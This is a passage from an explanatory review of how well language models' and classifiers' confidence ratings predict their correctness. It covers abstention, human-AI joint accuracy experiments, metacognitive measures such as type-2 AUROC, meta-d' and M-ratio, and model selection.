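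### Where abstention helps less

Abstention helps less once the obvious errors have been removed. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines only answers that a model gave with at least 0.95 confidence. The best signal for finding the remaining errors had an AUROC of 0.69 in one model and 0.73 in the other. Withholding a fifth of these answers raised accuracy by 3.1 and 5.5 points, respectively. The 3.1-point gain took accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7%, but accuracy would have reached 93% if every withheld answer had been wrong.

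Choosing which half of the questions to answer requires only a ranking by confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) therefore evaluates abstention with scores that depend only on the order of the ratings. Applying a fixed threshold requires calibrated confidence. For example, if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 80%.

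Training a model to abstain can also appear to improve its judgement when it has really improved its answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that this explains most of the apparent advantage of such training. A fair test would compare H2 − F2 before and after training, as well as the final accuracy.

### When a less accurate assistant helps more

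People can use their own judgement when an answer is doubtful, rather than just discard it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out how much an AI assistant's accuracy and metacognitive sensitivity each contribute when a person can accept or reject its advice.

In their simplest model, the person is right with the same probability h on every question and knows it. The assistant is right with probability θ. On a log-odds scale, its confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, d standard deviations apart. Its type-2 AUROC is then Φ(d/√2). The ideal person accepts the advice whenever the assistant's confidence implies a better than h chance of being right, so that

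joint accuracy = h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

Here Φ(r) is the share of the assistant's right answers that the person rejects, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects. The logit of a probability is its log-odds.

Take a person who gets 55% right alone. The first assistant also gets 55% right but has an AUROC of 0.99. The second gets 66% right and has an AUROC of 0.76. Over 100 questions, the formula gives:

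| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 52.3 of 55 | 54.9 of 66 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.8 of 45 | 17.5 of 34 |
| Questions left to the person | 45.5 | 28.6 |
| Of these, the person gets right | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Joint accuracy | 77% | 71% |

The less accurate assistant helps more because its low confidence shows the person where to step in. However, this result depends on an exceptionally high AUROC. If the first assistant's AUROC were 0.89, joint accuracy would be 70%, slightly worse than with the second assistant. Most published scores for language models are below that, so a realistic advantage in sensitivity may not make up for an 11-point deficit in accuracy.

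Sensitivity also stops mattering when the person is almost never right, because accepting all the advice is then best. The formula assumes the person does equally well on the questions the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong. If both find the same questions hard, as people and ChatGPT did in the drawing game, the person will do worse than h on the questions the assistant leaves to them.

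### The experiment with five assistants

Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 110 people recruited online. Each person watched 100 three-second animations of moving dots in four colours. For each one, they chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw an assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person had one of five assistants, with 21 to 23 people per assistant. The last column applies the formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

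| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's type-2 AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Predicted by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four assistants with 66% accuracy, greater sensitivity led to better decisions. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.99 multiplied the odds of a right final answer by about 2.2 (regression coefficient 1.62, standard error 0.24). It also added about 10 points to the margin by which the person and assistant together were more accurate than the better of the two alone.

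People also did better with the less accurate (55%) assistant than with three of the more accurate ones. Their odds of a right final answer with the assistants at 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89 were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times their odds with the 55% assistant, and all three differences were significant. The 55% assistant's lead over the assistant at 0.89 was five points, while the formula had predicted only about three.

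This is good evidence that people can use informative confidence ratings, at least when they get immediate feedback. Participants were shown a hundred correct answers, which gave them plenty of chances to learn how far to trust the ratings, but someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out whether it was right.

Evidence from real classifiers suggests a smaller effect. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers combined people's labels for distorted photographs with labels from 20 versions of five image classifiers, using a statistical rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right given the person's and the classifier's confidence. Predicted and observed joint accuracy correlated at 0.92. After adjusting for the accuracy of the people and the classifiers, a rise of 0.1 in a classifier's AUROC added only 0.7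 points to joint accuracy, about half of what the theory predicted. No one in the study had to decide whether to take advice, so the result shows what confidence ratings could contribute if people used them well.

*AI-supported clinical decision-making* has the same limitation. Its simulated physicians improved more when the AI's confidence was high for right predictions and low for wrong ones, but the simulation assumed that their trust would follow that confidence.

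### Trust in the assistant and use of its advice

In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system should report its long-run metacognitive sensitivity along with its confidence ratings, so that users know how much weight to give the ratings. They present no new data, but draw on earlier findings that confident advice can raise people's trust in an AI without making their decisions more accurate.

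In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern, and discussed their answers when they disagreed. Pairs of similar ability did better together than alone, apparently by sharing how confident they were. When one person was much better at the task, the pair did worse than the better person alone. Pescetelli and colleagues later found that pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from working together.

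Lee and colleagues distinguish trusting advice from using it well. A doctor might trust a diagnostic system exactly as much as it deserves and still combine its diagnosis badly with their own. The experiment with five assistants measured how well people used advice, since it scored their final answers.

That experiment doesn't test the central proposal, however, because participants saw the assistant's confidence in each answer but no summary of how informative that confidence was. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a meta-d' of 3.2 would mean little to most people. They suggest a thermometer-like scale, or a 5-to-10-minute demonstration that contrasts an AI whose confidence is informative with one whose confidence isn't. They also say that researchers still need to test whether such a report helps more than stating the share of answers that are correct.

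### Choosing between models as they run

Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, used estimated meta-d' to choose between two image classifiers. Their system works as follows:

1. Run both models on 100 images and estimate a meta-d' for each.
2. For each new image, take four numbers: both models' confidence and both models' latest meta-d'.
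3. Multiply the numbers by learned weights to predict how likely each model is to be right, and use the model with the higher prediction, with some allowance for trying the other one.
4. Compare the chosen answer with the correct label and update that model's weights.
5. Every 50 images, estimate meta-d' again from the latest 100.

The first task was to sort photographs into ten categories. After 300 images, the system was 4 to 8 points more accurate than the better model in each of four pairs. After 1,000 images, the lead was 1.4 to 3.5 points. In a second task, which mixed photographs with drawings and paintings, two pairs of stronger models gained 0.1 and 1.0 points after 4,000 images.

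These gains are not evidence that meta-d' helped, because Trinh and colleagues compared their system only with the better single model. A system that used the two confidence values without meta-d' might have done just as well. Trinh and colleagues also give no margins of error. If one of the two, the system or the better model, was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the images, the standard error of the gain over 1,000 images would be about 1.4 percentage points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

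The estimate of meta-d' doesn't suit the task either. Sorting images into ten categories isn't a two-way choice, so Trinh and colleagues fitted a relabelled meta-d' to the confidence in right and wrong answers. They didn't divide it by d', so it can serve as a rough measure of sensitivity, but it depends on performance, contrary to what they say. A hundred images are also too few for the estimate. One of the stronger models was 98.7% accurate, so it made about one mistake per 100 images and none in roughly a quarter of such batches.

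The selection rule also has the weakness that it only adds the weighted numbers together, so a higher meta-d' shifts a model's score by the same amount whether its confidence is high or low. The system should respond more strongly to differences in a model's confidence when that confidence is more informative. Multiplying confidence by meta-d' would have allowed the rule to use the estimate as intended.

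The system also needs the correct label after every choice. When labels arrive that quickly, each model's recent accuracy is an obvious alternative to meta-d', and comparing the two would test the idea better.

### Which number a user needs

Type-2 AUROC describes the confidence signal as the user receives it, including any loss from coarse ratings. M-ratio describes how well a model uses the information it has about its answers. The two can favour different models, as they did for DeepSeek on sentiment and Mistral on source. An invented example shows what follows for a user. Two models answer 1,000 two-choice questions and rate each answer high or low:

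| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 3 | 1 |
| Share correct | 93% | 69% |
| Meta-d' | 2 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 0.67 | 1 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| High-confidence answers: right / wrong | 554 / 10 | 308 / 67 |

F is the better choice for users. If they accept only high-confidence answers, they get more answers from F, and fewer than 2% of those are wrong, compared with 18% of G's. G's perfect M-ratio doesn't help them, because G has little information to use. A user who took G's score of 1 as a reason to trust its confidence would be misled, although Lee and colleagues suggest that M-ratio may be easier for users to interpret because 1 is the ideal.

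The M-ratios show a developer that F's confidence ratings leave some of its information about its errors unused. If the ratings used all of it, with the threshold unchanged, F would give 691 right answers and 6 wrong ones with high confidence. G's ratings already use all the information it has, so improving them would require G to get better at the task or gather more evidence before rating its answers.

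*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* recommends meta-d' wherever the task allows it. That is good advice for comparing how well models judge their answers, but the paper also says that what matters to society is whether confidence predicts correctness, whatever process produces that confidence. By that standard, a user should first check how well the confidence signal they receive predicts correctness.

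Type-2 AUROC alone is incomplete for a user because it does not measure how often the model is right. A hospital choosing a system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor would do better to set the share of cases its doctors can review, then compare the systems' error rates on the remaining cases.

| Purpose | Most useful measure |
|---|---|
| Deciding which of a model's answers to check first | Type-2 AUROC, for confidence in the form the user will see |
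| Choosing a system that withholds doubtful answers | Accuracy at the share of questions it will answer |
| Reading one rating as a probability, or setting a fixed threshold | Calibration, especially near the threshold |
| Choosing an assistant for a person | Joint accuracy in a trial with such people; failing that, accuracy and type-2 AUROC together |
| Finding out whether a model could judge its answers better | M-ratio, if the task offers a two-way choice |
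| Comparing self-judgement on open questions | Type-2 AUROC or normalised metacognitive information, at similar accuracy |
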